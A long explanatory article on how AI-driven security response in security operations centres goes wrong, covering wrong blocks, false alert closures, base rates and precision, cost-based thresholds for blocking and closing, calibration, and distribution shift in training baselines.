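# How AI-driven security response fails: wrong blocks, isolation during traffic surges, and real attacks closed as harmless

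## What do AI systems decide in security response, and how can they be wrong?

AI-driven security response uses machine-learning models, including large language models, to detect attacks on an organisation's computers and act against them. The software may block network traffic, lock an account or isolate a machine by cutting it off from the network. These actions are automatic responses when the software takes them without waiting for a person, and an automatic response that stops legitimate activity is a wrong block. The software may also close an alert, which is a detection tool's notice that some activity may be an attack. Closing an alert about a real attack as harmless is a false closure.

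Organisations automate these decisions mainly because there are too many of them. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that enterprises face more than 3,000 alerts a day and that many organisations leave nearly half of all alerts uninvestigated. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) gives lower figures from a survey of 250 people by Prophet Security, a company that sells AI for this work. The median was roughly 100 alerts a day, and the largest environments pulled the mean up to nearly 1,000. The same survey put the average investigation at about 75 minutes, according to *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored* (Davison, 2026). At that rate, 100 full investigations would take 125 hours, or about sixteen analysts' shifts, every day, so if a machine doesn't handle an alert, often nobody will.

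### The team and its tools

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that reviews alerts and responds to attacks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes how SOCs usually divide this work. Tier 1 analysts do triage, which means making the first decision to close an alert or pass it on for investigation. Tier 2 analysts investigate the alerts that Tier 1 passes on, and Tier 3 analysts do forensic work and hunt for intruders.

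A security team's central tool is the SIEM (security information and event management) system, which gathers logs from across the network into one searchable store and raises alerts when they match its rules. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on individual laptops and servers, monitors what programs do, and can isolate a machine (cut it off from the network) to contain a suspected attack. A SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform carries out scripted responses. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) describes these scripts as predefined "playbooks" that dictate some of the actions to take when a specific event occurs. A playbook may contain no AI itself, but a score produced by AI often triggers it. The newest tool is the triage agent, a large language model that searches logs and then closes or escalates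 an alert.

### One suspicious login

Suppose an accounts clerk in Leeds signs in at 9 a.m. every morning from the same laptop. One night at ten past two, someone enters her correct password from an unfamiliar browser in another country. The systems described below are real Microsoft products: Entra ID Protection, which assesses logins, and the Defender security suite.

The login service first writes a log entry with the network address, device, browser and location. Microsoft infers the location from the network address. A detector then compares the entry with the clerk's baseline, which is what the model has learned about her normal activity. A new employee has no baseline, so Microsoft switches this check off for at least five days while the algorithm learns the person's habits. The output is a low, medium or high risk level, which indicates how likely it is that an outsider has the clerk's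 credentials. Some checks run offline, after the login. One compares the distance between two logins with the time between them. Findings from offline checks can take up to 48 hours to appear in reports, so a login that passed at two in the morning may be marked risky the next day.

The organisation writes rules that determine how the system responds to each risk level. According to Microsoft, these rules can allow the login, block it, or require a second proof of identity, such as a prompt on the user's phone. If the model rates this login medium and the organisation acts only on high, the stranger gets in.

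Within the hour, a new mailbox rule starts forwarding the clerk's mail to an outside address, and her account tries to reach a file server she has never used. Each event could be innocent. Defender combines such signals from machines, accounts and email into one incident, then identifies which accounts and devices the attacker controls. The SOC receives an alert about the incident, and a Tier 1 analyst or a triage agent might check whether the clerk is travelling and whether the same address has tried other accounts. But Defender may act before triage. Once the evidence is strong enough, it disables the account or isolates the laptop itself, and staff investigate afterwards. Microsoft calls this automatic attack disruption.

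Software can thus take every step from the log entry to the lockout without human involvement, and it can dismiss a case the same way. When Microsoft's system determines that a risk was a false positive, or that the user has cleared it by passing an identity check, it dismisses the risk and records the reason as "AI confirmed sign-in safe". A triage agent with permission to close alerts can likewise remove them from the SOC's queue on its own. People mostly make their decisions before or after these steps. Beforehand, they decide which risk level triggers which rule, which accounts the automation must leave alone, and what an agent may close. Afterward, they decide when to restore a disabled account.

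### The main automatic actions

Few of these actions are permanent. They differ more in who finds out that one was a mistake.

| Action | How staff reverse it | Who notices a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Block a network address | Delete the block; traffic resumes | People behind that address, often customers or partners outside the organisation |
| Lock an account | Re-enable it, sometimes after a password change | The user, at the next attempt to work; for an account that a program uses, whoever depends on the program |
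| Isolate a machine | Release it from the security console | The machine's user, or everyone who relies on it if it is a server |
| Quarantine an email | Release the message | Often nobody, until the sender or recipient asks about it |
| Close an alert | Reopen it, if the logs still exist | Usually nobody, until a later search or visible damage |

Microsoft tells customers that their security teams can undo all of Defender's automatic actions. The design supports this, since an isolated device stays connected to the security services and the isolation expires after a limited time. But undoing an action doesn't repair the harm it has already caused. A shop still loses the orders it couldn't take during an isolation, and an intruder may have had a week inside the network by the time someone reopens a wrongly closed alert.

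Reversing a wrong action also requires someone who can still log in. Microsoft's *Configure and enable risk policies* advises organisations to exempt emergency administrator accounts from the login rules, in case a badly written rule locks out every administrator. It also says that blocking sometimes stops legitimate users, and recommends a second identity check as a milder action. This check lets a real employee continue after a few seconds, but it also lets in an attacker who has also obtained the second factor.

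### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

Detectors of this kind generally give each event a score, which is a number or level showing how suspicious it is. The system acts on the event or raises an alert when the score reaches a threshold. An event is either part of an attack or harmless, and the system either flags it or does not, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | System flags the event | System does not flag it |
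|---|---|---|
| **Real attack** | True positive: attack caught | False negative: attack missed |
| **Harmless event** | False positive: false alarm, or a wrong block if the system acts | True negative: normal work continues |

Three measures come from these four counts:

- Recall is the share of real attacks that the detector flags: true positives divided by all real attacks.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that it flags: false positives divided by all harmless events.
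- Precision is the share of flagged events that are real attacks: true positives divided by everything flagged.

Some invented numbers show how they move. Out of 1,000 logins, attackers make 10 and employees make 990. With the threshold at 90 out of 100, the system blocks 6 attackers and 4 employees. Recall is 60%, precision is 60%, and the false-positive rate is 0.4%. The organisation finds four missed attackers unacceptable and lowers the threshold to 60. Now the system blocks 9 attackers and 50 employees. Recall has risen to 90%, the false-positive rate to about 5%, and precision has collapsed to 15%. Three more attackers stopped has cost 46 more employees locked out. Moving the threshold back reverses the bargain, and no setting escapes it; only a model or data that better separates attackers from employees can do that. (Real attacks are usually much rarer than one login in a hundred,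 which makes precision worse still.)

Microsoft describes the same trade-off for its own risk levels. Acting only on high-risk logins usually interrupts fewer users than also acting on medium or low risk, but it might not stop an attacker whose login was rated lower. Where the system raises alerts instead of blocking, a low threshold can also produce too many false positives. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a flood of them causes "alert fatigue", in which analysts miss real incidents or respond late. Past some point, a more sensitive detector can therefore lead an organisation to catch fewer attacks.

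What a vendor's accuracy figure means depends on which measure it uses. Microsoft reports, from its own production data, that Defender's containment actions have a confidence of 99% or higher, by which it means precision. If that figure is accurate, up to one in every hundred containments could be wrong. The figure doesn't measure recall, the share of real attacks that are detected. A detector that acted only on the most blatant attacks could reach 99% precision and miss nearly all the others.

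Triage has its own four outcomes, separate from detection's. Ndichu and colleagues describe filters that sort each alert into "pass" or "suppress". If a filter suppresses an alert about a real attack, the attack is missed even though the detector caught it. High recall in the detector therefore does not guarantee high recall for the whole chain.

### Complaints and silence

Someone affected by a wrong block has a reason to report it. A clerk who cannot open her mail calls the help desk, which already has a way to reach the SOC. In a 2026 survey of SOC staff by the SANS Institute, a security-training organisation, 77% named user-reported issues as a trigger for a response (Crowley, 2026, *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*). When a real attack is closed as harmless, the victim does not know yet, and only the attacker is aware of the error. It comes to light if someone goes hunting through old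 logs, if an outsider sends a warning, or if the damage becomes obvious.

Mistaken blocks and needless identity checks can go unreported. A customer whom a website blocks may shop elsewhere, and an employee who passes a needless check has no reason to report it. Microsoft rightly describes this as a benefit, since users can clear their own risk without contacting the help desk, but it also means the security team doesn't receive the complaints that would have revealed a poorly tuned detector.

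Over time, complaints push a team to raise thresholds and add exemptions, but misses create no similar pressure unless the team looks for them. Most teams do not measure them. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) found that 45% of respondents judged their security AI by time and cost savings, while only 25% tracked recall and 17% formally tracked the false-positive rate. A tool that closes alerts quickly but wrongly would look good when judged by time and cost savings. Crowley similarly worries that AI in the SOC could perform badly and "no one will know when it does."

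### Whose error is it?

A wrong lockout looks the same to the person locked out whether the cause is the model, its input, the rules around it, or the software that carries out the action. Each cause needs a different fix.

If she really is abroad with a new laptop and the model rates her login as high risk, the rating is a false positive. Microsoft says that low and medium ratings from its check for stolen session tokens, the small files that keep a user logged in, are more likely than normal to be false positives. A common cause of such errors is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use.

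A sound model can also be wrong because its input is bad. Suppose an employee logs in at nine on a winter morning in London, flies to New York and logs in there at two in the afternoon, local time. Ten hours have passed, enough for a flight of about eight. If the London login is recorded in universal time and the New York login in local time, and nobody has aligned the two, they look only five hours apart, and a travel check that works correctly will flag the second one. The Australian guidance lists time synchronisation among the problems that organisations must solve before a SIEM works properly, along with fields that have different names in different logs. It also describes an organisation that collects logs from only ten of its twelve directory servers, the machines that manage accounts and logins. An attack on the other two raises no alert in the SIEM, however good the detector.

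In a rule error, the model's score is correct but the policy responds to it badly. For example, a policy that blocks every medium-risk login, when a second identity check would have been enough, will lock out many people whom the model rated as only mildly suspicious. Software errors occur at the last step, when the score and the rule are both right but a bug blocks a whole office instead of one address, or fails to lift the block afterwards. Retraining the model would help with only the first of these errors, the one involving the clerk on her trip. To find out which error occurred, investigators need the log entry as the model received it, the score, the rule in force at the time and a record of the action, none of which is in the complaint.

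### How common is it in 2026?

Most SOCs now use AI in some form, but far fewer have made it part of a defined workflow. In Crowley's survey of 444 security staff, 79% use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have built them into a workflow this way. Bromiley's survey of 536 people found that 78% use AI in their security strategy, up from 50% in 2025. That sample leans towards adopters, because every respondent's organisation was already using AI or planning to. A security vendor also sponsored the survey, and Bromiley works for Prophet Security. Prophet's own figure, reported by Kohgadai, is lower, with 40% running AI in their SOC and another 56% evaluating or piloting it. The figures probably differ because the surveys asked different questions, since an analyst who pastes a log into a chatbot is using AI even if the SOC doesn't run any.

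Automatic action is rarer than AI use in general. In Bromiley's survey, 39% named automated incident response as a use, and 7% of those with AI in place described it as fully autonomous, with very little oversight. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), lists automated lock-down among the uses of AI in defence and describes teams still experimenting with groups of agents that act against attacks and check one another. These figures don't measure how many blocks or closures happen without a person. They also leave out automation built into products such as Defender, which respondents may not think of as AI.

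Practitioners have limited trust in AI decisions made without human involvement. Among Bromiley's respondents, 37% said they were confident in such decisions for incident response, and 37% for alert triage. Fewer (30%) were confident in AI confirming that a threat is real, the judgement on which both tasks depend.

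## How often is an automatic block wrong, and when is it still worth making?

A detector can judge 99.9% of harmless events correctly and still be wrong in most of the blocks it triggers, because real attacks are so rare. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) analyzes this problem in security monitoring. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all events that are attacks. People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge an alarm by the quality of the detector and forget how rare attacks are. Axelsson's first example is a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because far more healthy people than sick people test positive.

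### Precision when attacks are rare

Bayes' theorem gives the precision of any detector from its prevalence, recall and false-positive rate:

precision = (prevalence × recall) ÷ [(prevalence × recall) + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate]

Suppose a company handles a million sessions (continuous connections by a user or a program) a day, and 100 of them are malicious. Its detector has a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and software blocks everything the detector flags. The software blocks 99 malicious sessions, but it also blocks 0.1% of the other 999,900, which is about 1,000, so only 9% of its blocks are right.

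| Change to the example | Right blocks | Wrong blocks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Recall rises to 100% | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| False-positive rate falls to 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| False-positive rate falls to 0.0001% | 99 | 1 | 99% |
| Malicious sessions rise to 10,000 | 9,900 | 990 | 91% |

Better recall barely improves precision, which depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate and the number of attacks. The last row shows the same detector on a day with many more attacks. Axelsson reached the same conclusion for a small site with two intrusions a day among a million log records. Even with perfect recall, the detector needed a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, precision fell to about 2%, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care about the alarms at that rate.

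Those rates also depend on the unit being counted. Axelsson groups the million records into 100,000 events of ten records each. If the same detector raises 100 false alarms a day, its false-positive rate is 0.1% per event but 0.01% per record. For staff, the rate per person matters more. At 0.1% per session, an employee who opens 20 sessions a day will be wrongly blocked about once every 50 working days, and a company with 1,000 such employees will have 20 wrong blocks a day.

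Attacks can be rare even among events that a tool has flagged as suspicious. *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance* (Teuwen, Baggen and colleagues, 2025) examines five weeks of network alerts from a working SOC that monitors an educational institution. Because none of the 24.5 million alerts concerned a real incident, the study used a version of the data into which researchers had replayed ten successful attacks. These attacks produced 616 alerts, or about one in 40,000. Switching off noisy detection rules raised that share to roughly one in 100 in the most heavily filtered version. This filtering improves precision without changing the model, but it can miss an attack that only a disabled rule would have caught.

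Combining evidence also raises precision. The odds of an attack after a flag equal the odds before it multiplied by recall divided by the false-positive rate, which is Bayes' theorem in odds form. In the example, the odds start at 1 to 9,999, and the detector's flag multiplies them by 990, giving about 1 to 10. A second signal that is 100 times as common in attacks as in harmless sessions would raise the odds to about 10 to 1, a 91% probability. This is why it helps to combine signals from devices, accounts and email before acting, as Microsoft's Defender does. The multiplication is valid only if the signals' errors are independent, which they aren't when two detectors read the same faulty log.

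### Accuracy figures

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor measure of a detector when attacks are rare. The detector in the example makes 1,001 errors in a million decisions, so it is 99.9% accurate. A detector that never flagged anything would miss all 100 attacks and still be 99.99% accurate.

The security company CrowdStrike (2025) reports that its triage agent, Charlotte AI Detection Triage, agreed with the company's own analysts on more than 98% of triage decisions. Elsewhere the company calls this "over 98% accuracy". The announcement doesn't give the share of those decisions that concerned real attacks. If it was 2% or less, a tool that closed every alert as harmless would have agreed with the analysts at least 98% of the time. Cases where the agent and the analysts made the same mistake also count as agreement.

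CrowdStrike estimates that the agent saves a customer more than 40 hours a week on average, at five minutes an alert, which implies about 480 alerts a week. Disagreement on 2% of them would be nearly ten alerts. A customer would want to know how many of those were needless escalations and how many were false closures, especially since customers can use the agent's output to trigger automatic containment of a machine.

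### Confidence scores and calibration

Precision describes a whole batch of flagged events, but a decision to block one session needs the probability that this session is an attack. A model's score is such a probability only if the model is calibrated, which ordinary classifiers aren't guaranteed to be. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) informally defines calibration as a model's confidence corresponding to how often it is right. Among sessions that score 0.8, for example, about 80% should be attacks. To check this, engineers group labelled sessions that the model hasn't trained on by score, then compare each group's average score with the share that were attacks. A common correction, isotonic regression, replaces each raw score with a value fitted to those observed shares.

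A mismatch in base rates is enough to make a model's score misleading as a probability. Engineers often train on data with a far higher share of attacks than live traffic, so that the model has enough examples to learn from. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proves a formula for correcting a probability when the base rate changes but attacks and harmless events otherwise look the same. The correction divides the model's odds by the odds of an attack in the training data, then multiplies by the odds in live use. Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of attacks and harmless sessions scores a session at 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1. If one live session in 10,000 is an attack, the corrected odds are about 1 to 101, which is a probability of about 1%.

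The correction needs the base rate, meaning the share of live alerts that are attack-related, which is hard to know in advance. In one data set used in *STRAL* (Ndichu and Ozawa, 2026), attack-related alerts made up 0.20% of the training portion and 1.17% of the later stream, although some of that difference may come from how the researchers divided the data.

Some security scores are meant to represent a false-positive rate rather than the probability of an attack. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, argues that users of security detectors need each score to correspond to a fixed false-positive rate, and proposes a calibration method that does this. On one test set, the actual rate stayed within 2.3% of the intended one, in relative terms, for rates from 10% down to 0.1%. This helps predict how many false alarms a threshold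 will produce. But a product could then show 99.9% for a session because only one harmless session in 1,000 scores as high, even though only 9% of the sessions that the detector in the example flags at that threshold are malicious.

A triage agent's confidence score may only rate how well the evidence supports a verdict, rather than measure how often such verdicts are correct. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes a system in which the model that gives the final verdict is instructed to reserve a confidence of 0.8 or more for verdicts that the evidence directly supports. The instruction is sensible, but someone still has to compare the verdicts with known outcomes to find out how often those scored 0.8 are right.

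Researchers who do make such comparisons find uneven results. *Toward Autonomous and Efficient Cybersecurity* (2025) reports the average gap between confidence and accuracy for several intrusion detectors. For one neural network, the gap was 0.68 percentage points in one comparison and 7.67 in another. If 0.01% of events are attacks, even the smaller gap is 68 times the attack rate. In live traffic, easy harmless events would dominate this average, so a small average gap could hide bad calibration among the few high scores that trigger blocks.

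### The rule for blocking

A block that is probably wrong can still be the right decision, because the best action is the one with the lowest expected loss. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large credit card transaction even though it is most likely legitimate, because approving a fraudulent one would cost much more than refusing a legitimate one.

For an automatic response, let p be the chance that the event is an attack. Let L be the loss avoided by acting now instead of waiting for a person to review it, and C the cost of a wrong block. Blocking has an expected benefit of p × L and an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. It is worth doing when the benefit is larger:

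p × L > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to p > C ÷ (C + L)

Here is the rule for two machines, with invented costs:

| | Employee's laptop | Payment server |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrong block (C) | $1,000 | $300,000 |
| Loss avoided by acting now (L) | $99,000 | $100,000 |
| Block when p exceeds | 1% | 75% |
| Expected result of blocking at p = 9% | gain of $8,000 | loss of $264,000 |
| Expected result of blocking at p = 80% | gain of $79,000 | gain of $20,000 |

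If each flagged laptop has a 9% chance of being under attack, the company should isolate all of them, even though about ten out of eleven isolations will be mistakes. It should not take the payment server offline on the same evidence.

Only the ratio of the two costs affects the threshold, so a team doesn't strictly need dollar figures and can instead ask how many wrong blocks it would accept to stop one attack now. For the laptop, the answer is 99. For the server, it takes three correct blocks to offset one wrong one.

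L covers only the harm that would happen while waiting for an analyst, so it is easy to overstate. If an analyst will look at the laptop within ten minutes, and an intruder could do another $5,000 of damage in that time, the threshold rises from 1% to 17% and the 9% block is no longer worth making. Slower review raises L and so lowers the threshold, regardless of how good the detector is.

Using a batch's precision as p is also a mistake when the scores could separate the batch further. In the example, all 99 attacks might be among 200 of the 1,099 flagged sessions. Blocking those 200 makes sense for a laptop under almost any plausible estimate of the harm from a wrong block, but blocking the other 899 only does harm.

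### The rule for closing an alert

In triage, the software should close an alert only when p, the chance that the alert is a real attack, is below R ÷ (R + M), where R is the cost of investigating a harmless alert and M is the loss avoided by investigating a real attack. If investigating a harmless alert costs $100 of an analyst's time and investigating a real attack avoids a loss of $99,900, the threshold is 0.1%.

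Under the two rules, with these figures, software would close a laptop alert below 0.1% and isolate the machine above 1%, and an analyst would investigate anything in between. For the payment server, the analyst's range runs from 0.1% to 75%. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses the same difficulty. It proposes policies of waiting before acting, because acting on every signal is costly and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

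The closing rule makes sense when applied to real alert volumes. In the data that Teuwen and colleagues used, investigating all 24.5 million alerts at $100 each would cost $2.45 billion, to find ten attacks worth about $1 million at the figures above. An organisation in that position has to close nearly all its alerts without looking at them. R is also more than wages when analysts are short of time, because each needless investigation displaces another.

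Good-looking statistics are even easier to get for closures than for blocks. When attacks are rare, the absence of an alarm is almost always correct, whatever the detector's recall. Axelsson calls this the base-rate fallacy in reverse. Closing every alert in the Teuwen data would have been right more than 99.99% of the time and would have missed all ten attacks.

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, tested a cost-based threshold in a simulation. They treated each record in UNSW-NB15, a public set of labelled network traffic, as an alert, and weighted a missed attack ten times as heavily as a false alarm. With that weighting, the formula gives an escalation threshold of 1 ÷ 11, or about a 9% probability of an attack.

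| Model and rule | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, raw score of 0.5 or more | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest, calibrated score of 9% or more | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |
| Logistic regression, raw score of 0.5 or more | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression, calibrated score of 9% or more | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |

The direction of the result is convincing, since a threshold of 0.5 makes no sense when one error counts ten times as much as the other. The size of the gain is less convincing because Chowdhury and Tanvir changed the threshold and the calibration together, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. Attacks were also common in this data, as the tens of thousands of misses show. In a stream where one alert in 40,000 is real, a rule that flags this many harmless records would overwhelm the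 analysts.

### Estimating the costs

The rule depends on accurate values for C and L, which organisations rarely have. If the true L for the laptop is $9,900 instead of $99,000, the threshold rises from 1% to 9.2%, and the block at 9% goes from clearly worthwhile to slightly wasteful. Lee, Fan and colleagues warn in *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response* (2002) that trying to express every factor in dollars and probabilities usually misleads, and they recommend comparing relative magnitudes.

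On their scale, an attack that gains full control of a machine has a base damage of 100 and a response cost of 40 to 60, so it deserves a response. Scanning a network for weaknesses has a damage of 2 and a response cost of 5 to 7, so the system should only log it. They also point out that a wrong block can do as much harm as a denial-of-service attack, because both cut off a legitimate user's access to a service. They multiply both damage and response cost by the importance of the target. Doubling both C and L leaves the threshold unchanged, so an important machine doesn't automatically call for a more cautious or a bolder one.

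Accounting mistakes can be as harmful as bad estimates. Elkan shows that people easily write down contradictory costs because they measure them from different baselines. Here the baseline is waiting for review. Blocking now cannot undo damage the attacker did before the alert, so that damage belongs in neither C nor L. Any disruption that a correct block causes should also be subtracted from L.

The rule's worst weakness is that it treats each block as independent. If four servers share the payment traffic, wrongly isolating one may do little harm, because the other three take over its work. Isolating all four stops payments altogether. When one faulty input can cause all four to be wrongly isolated at once, C has to be the cost of losing the whole service.

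### Published precision for automatic containment

Microsoft's figure of 99% or higher for Defender's containment actions would exceed even the payment server's 75% threshold if it holds for that kind of server. Microsoft calculates the figure by classifying each hit as true or false, using machine-learning outputs, correlation across its products, and expert-led incident classification. It runs new detectors in audit mode first, then gradually releases those that meet its quality requirements. These precautions are sound, but the company's overview doesn't state the number of actions, the period, or separate results for disabled accounts and isolated machines. Because machine-learning outputs help classify the hits, a false hit could also be counted as true if the detector and the classification process make the same mistake.

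Microsoft has published much more detail about a related product that raises alerts but does not contain attacks. Freitas and Gharib (2026), in *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot*, evaluated an agent that investigates security incidents for malicious activity that existing alerts have missed. Over 120 days, customers at 208 organisations graded 1,088 of its alerts and judged 871 correct, a precision of 80.1%. Allowing only for sampling error, the plausible range is 77.6% to 82.3%. Microsoft had earlier announced that the same agent's precision was above 85% "in recent months". The two figures may cover different periods and alerts, so neither can be assumed to be a fixed property of the product.

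The 80.1% also comes from favourable conditions, because the agent only examines incidents that other software has already prioritised. In a separate test on ten complex incidents, such as ransomware attacks, precision was 97%. That test used a newer model, which may explain part of the difference, but every case was also a real attack with some of its alerts removed. The customer grades are biased too, because only 208 of the tens of thousands of organisations that use the agent supplied them.

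Precision was also higher for activity after an intruder had got in (81.0%) than for the first break-in (72.9%), when there is less evidence and an unusual login may be innocent. The plausible range for the first break-in was 64.1% to 80.2%. If a company used those early alerts to trigger automatic isolation, nearly all of them would justify isolating the laptop. For the payment server, the range includes the 75% threshold, so the published data don't show whether isolating it would save or lose money.

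## How does training data come to misrepresent live activity?

The rules for blocking and for closing alerts both depend on p, the probability that an event is an attack. A model learns to estimate p from its training data. When live activity differs from that data, which is called distribution shift, the same score can correspond to a different probability than it did in training, even though the model has not changed.

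### Three forms of distribution shift

Let x stand for everything the model receives about an event, such as the hour of a login or the size of a file transfer. Let y stand for the truth about the event, attack or harmless. *ADAPT* (2025), a paper on malware detection, separates three forms of shift by the probability that changes:

- Covariate shift is a change in p(x), how often each kind of input occurs. A company installs new backup software, for example, and large overnight transfers become common.
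- Label shift is a change in p(y), the share of events that are attacks. It happens when a criminal group starts a phishing campaign against the company.
- Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), the probability that an event with given features is an attack. A command that once came almost only from intruders might become a routine step in a popular developer tool.

By Bayes' theorem, a change in p(y) usually also changes p(y|x), so the definition of label shift needs another condition. *Shift Happens* (2021) specifies that p(x|y) stays the same, which means that attacks and harmless events each look as they did before.

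Covariate shift makes a model unreliable only when the new inputs are of a kind it had few examples of in training, because its scores for them are then little better than guesses. Elkan's correction deals with label shift if someone knows the new prevalence. Concept shift has no such formula, because what the model learned about a pattern is no longer true. Michel, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* that the boundary between attack and harmless activity can move while the data keeps the same overall distribution. A team that monitors only the inputs would miss this change.

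In practice the forms occur together, and *Transcending Transcend* (2020) warns that it can be extremely difficult to tell how much error each causes. Security researchers therefore often call all of them "concept drift". Michel and colleagues consider attack detection a worst case for any system that reacts only after drift occurs. Attackers adopt new tools as soon as they appear and change tactics because SOCs track them, while new legitimate behaviour keeps appearing on the same network.

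### A baseline from a quiet month

Quiet-period bias is the error caused by training on a period with unusually little traffic or unusually few attacks. Training on too little traffic tends to make the system block legitimate activity, and training on too few attacks tends to make it close real attacks as harmless.

Suppose a website's baseline comes from a month in which it averaged 1,000 requests a minute, with a standard deviation of 100. Engineers set the alarm at 1,400, four standard deviations above the average. If traffic follows a bell curve, about one normal minute in 32,000 exceeds that level, which produces one false alarm about every three weeks.

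Then business picks up, and ordinary traffic averages 1,500 requests a minute with a standard deviation of 150. The alarm threshold is now 100 requests below the average, so about 75% of normal minutes trigger it, or roughly 1,080 false alarms a day. If the alarm starts automatic blocking, the site would block legitimate customers for a total of about 18 hours a day.

Moving the alarm to 2,100, four standard deviations above the new average, fixes this, but a baseline from a busy period has the opposite fault. If traffic later falls back to 1,000 with a standard deviation of 100, an attack that doubles it to 2,000 will exceed 2,100 in only about one minute in six. (A sudden surge of real visitors is a further problem, since even an up-to-date baseline may not include one.)

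Some commercial products build their first baseline from much less than a month of traffic. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2025), announced protection against floods of web requests that establishes a baseline "within minutes of activation" and automatically applies rules when traffic deviates from it. Elsewhere, AWS says the profiling takes no more than 15 minutes. Google Cloud says its equivalent needs at least an hour of normal traffic before it can detect attacks and suggest rules. A baseline built from an hour of traffic starting at 3 a.m. on a Sunday would not include the traffic typical of a Monday morning. This matters less if the product keeps updating its baseline, but the first few hours of protection would still depend on the traffic that arrived when an administrator switched it on.

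A baseline can also leave out part of the traffic it is supposed to describe. Customers can restrict which requests the AWS protection observes, but AWS recommends against this because it can make the baseline inaccurate and weaken detection.

A configuration rule for US defence networks, which ATO Pathways lists as *Products collecting baselines for anomaly-based detection must have their baselines rebuilt*, requires new baselines when administrators expect traffic patterns to change significantly. That covers planned changes such as an exercise or an office move, but it doesn't help with growth that nobody predicted.

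### Scores from a period with few attacks

Now suppose a triage model trained on alerts of which 0.2% concerned real attacks, and the share later rises to 1.2%. Ndichu and Ozawa's data contained a gap of about this size. If only the prevalence has changed, Elkan's correction applies. For an alert that the model scores at 10%:

- The model's odds are 10 to 90, or 0.111.
- The odds of an attack have risen from 0.2 ÷ 99.8 to 1.2 ÷ 98.8, which is a factor of 6.06.
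- The corrected odds are 0.111 × 6.06 = 0.673, a probability of about 40%.

The model still ranks alerts correctly, and its recall at a fixed threshold is unchanged because attacks look the same as before. But the threshold is now wrong. With the costs used earlier, software should close an alert when the probability of an attack is below 0.1%. After the change, an alert that scores 0.1% has a true probability of about 0.6%, so 10,000 such alerts would contain about 60 real attacks instead of 10. To stay within the 0.1% limit, the software should now close only alerts that score below about 0.017%. Without this correction, it closes too many alerts when attackers are most active.

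The correction is simple arithmetic, but deciding whether to apply it is harder. Suppose the SOC notices that high-scoring alerts have become more frequent. If attacks have become more common (label shift), an alert scored at 10% should be corrected to about 40%. If employees have instead installed software whose harmless activity resembles an attack in ways the model already accounts for (covariate shift), the 10% score is still correct. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) notes that, under its assumptions, the two cannot be told apart from the data alone. Someone has to investigate a sample of the new alerts and count the attacks.

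### Patterns missing from the training data

A two-week training window has about an even chance of including a job that runs once a month, and about one chance in 26 of including a job that runs once a year. *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007) gives a similar example of a monthly maintenance task that transfers large files, which may not run during training and will probably trigger an alert when it later runs. The guide also describes the opposite mistake, in which an intruder is already active during training and the baseline includes the intruder's traffic as normal. The guide is old, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has never finalised a replacement.

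Current products have the same gaps. Elastic's *Spike in Remote File Transfers* is a machine-learning rule that detects unusual file transfers. In its documentation, Elastic lists scheduled backups, software updates and end-of-month reporting among the known causes of false alarms, and advises customers to write exceptions for them.

A longer training window would capture the month-end reports and perhaps the year-end accounts. Other events may have no precedent. In a failover, a standby server takes over from one that has failed and within seconds handles traffic it has never received. After a merger, thousands of unfamiliar accounts start opening the company's files. Both look like an intrusion to a detector that scores activity by how new it is, and isolating the standby server would undo the recovery.

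A baseline can also miss an activity that is in the training data, if the model averages it away. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a company network modelled on Google's published infrastructure, where nightly backups raised traffic on one internal network to about 30 times its daytime level. A baseline that compared traffic with all hours of the day found only 2 of 14 attacks that copied data across that network. All the false alarms from baselines of this kind concerned backup traffic. A baseline that compared each hour with the same hour on other days found 7 of the 14 attacks, with no false alarms. Canale wrote the hourly version after noticing the gap, so the result shows that engineers can repair a known omission, but not that they would have found it in advance.

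Canale's simulation also included a service launch, a reorganisation and a holiday. With simple behavioural baselines, these events raised false alarms from 317 to 393 a day. A system that combined several weak signals before raising an alert produced fewer false alarms, 30 a day rising to 35, because one novel event was usually not enough to trigger it.

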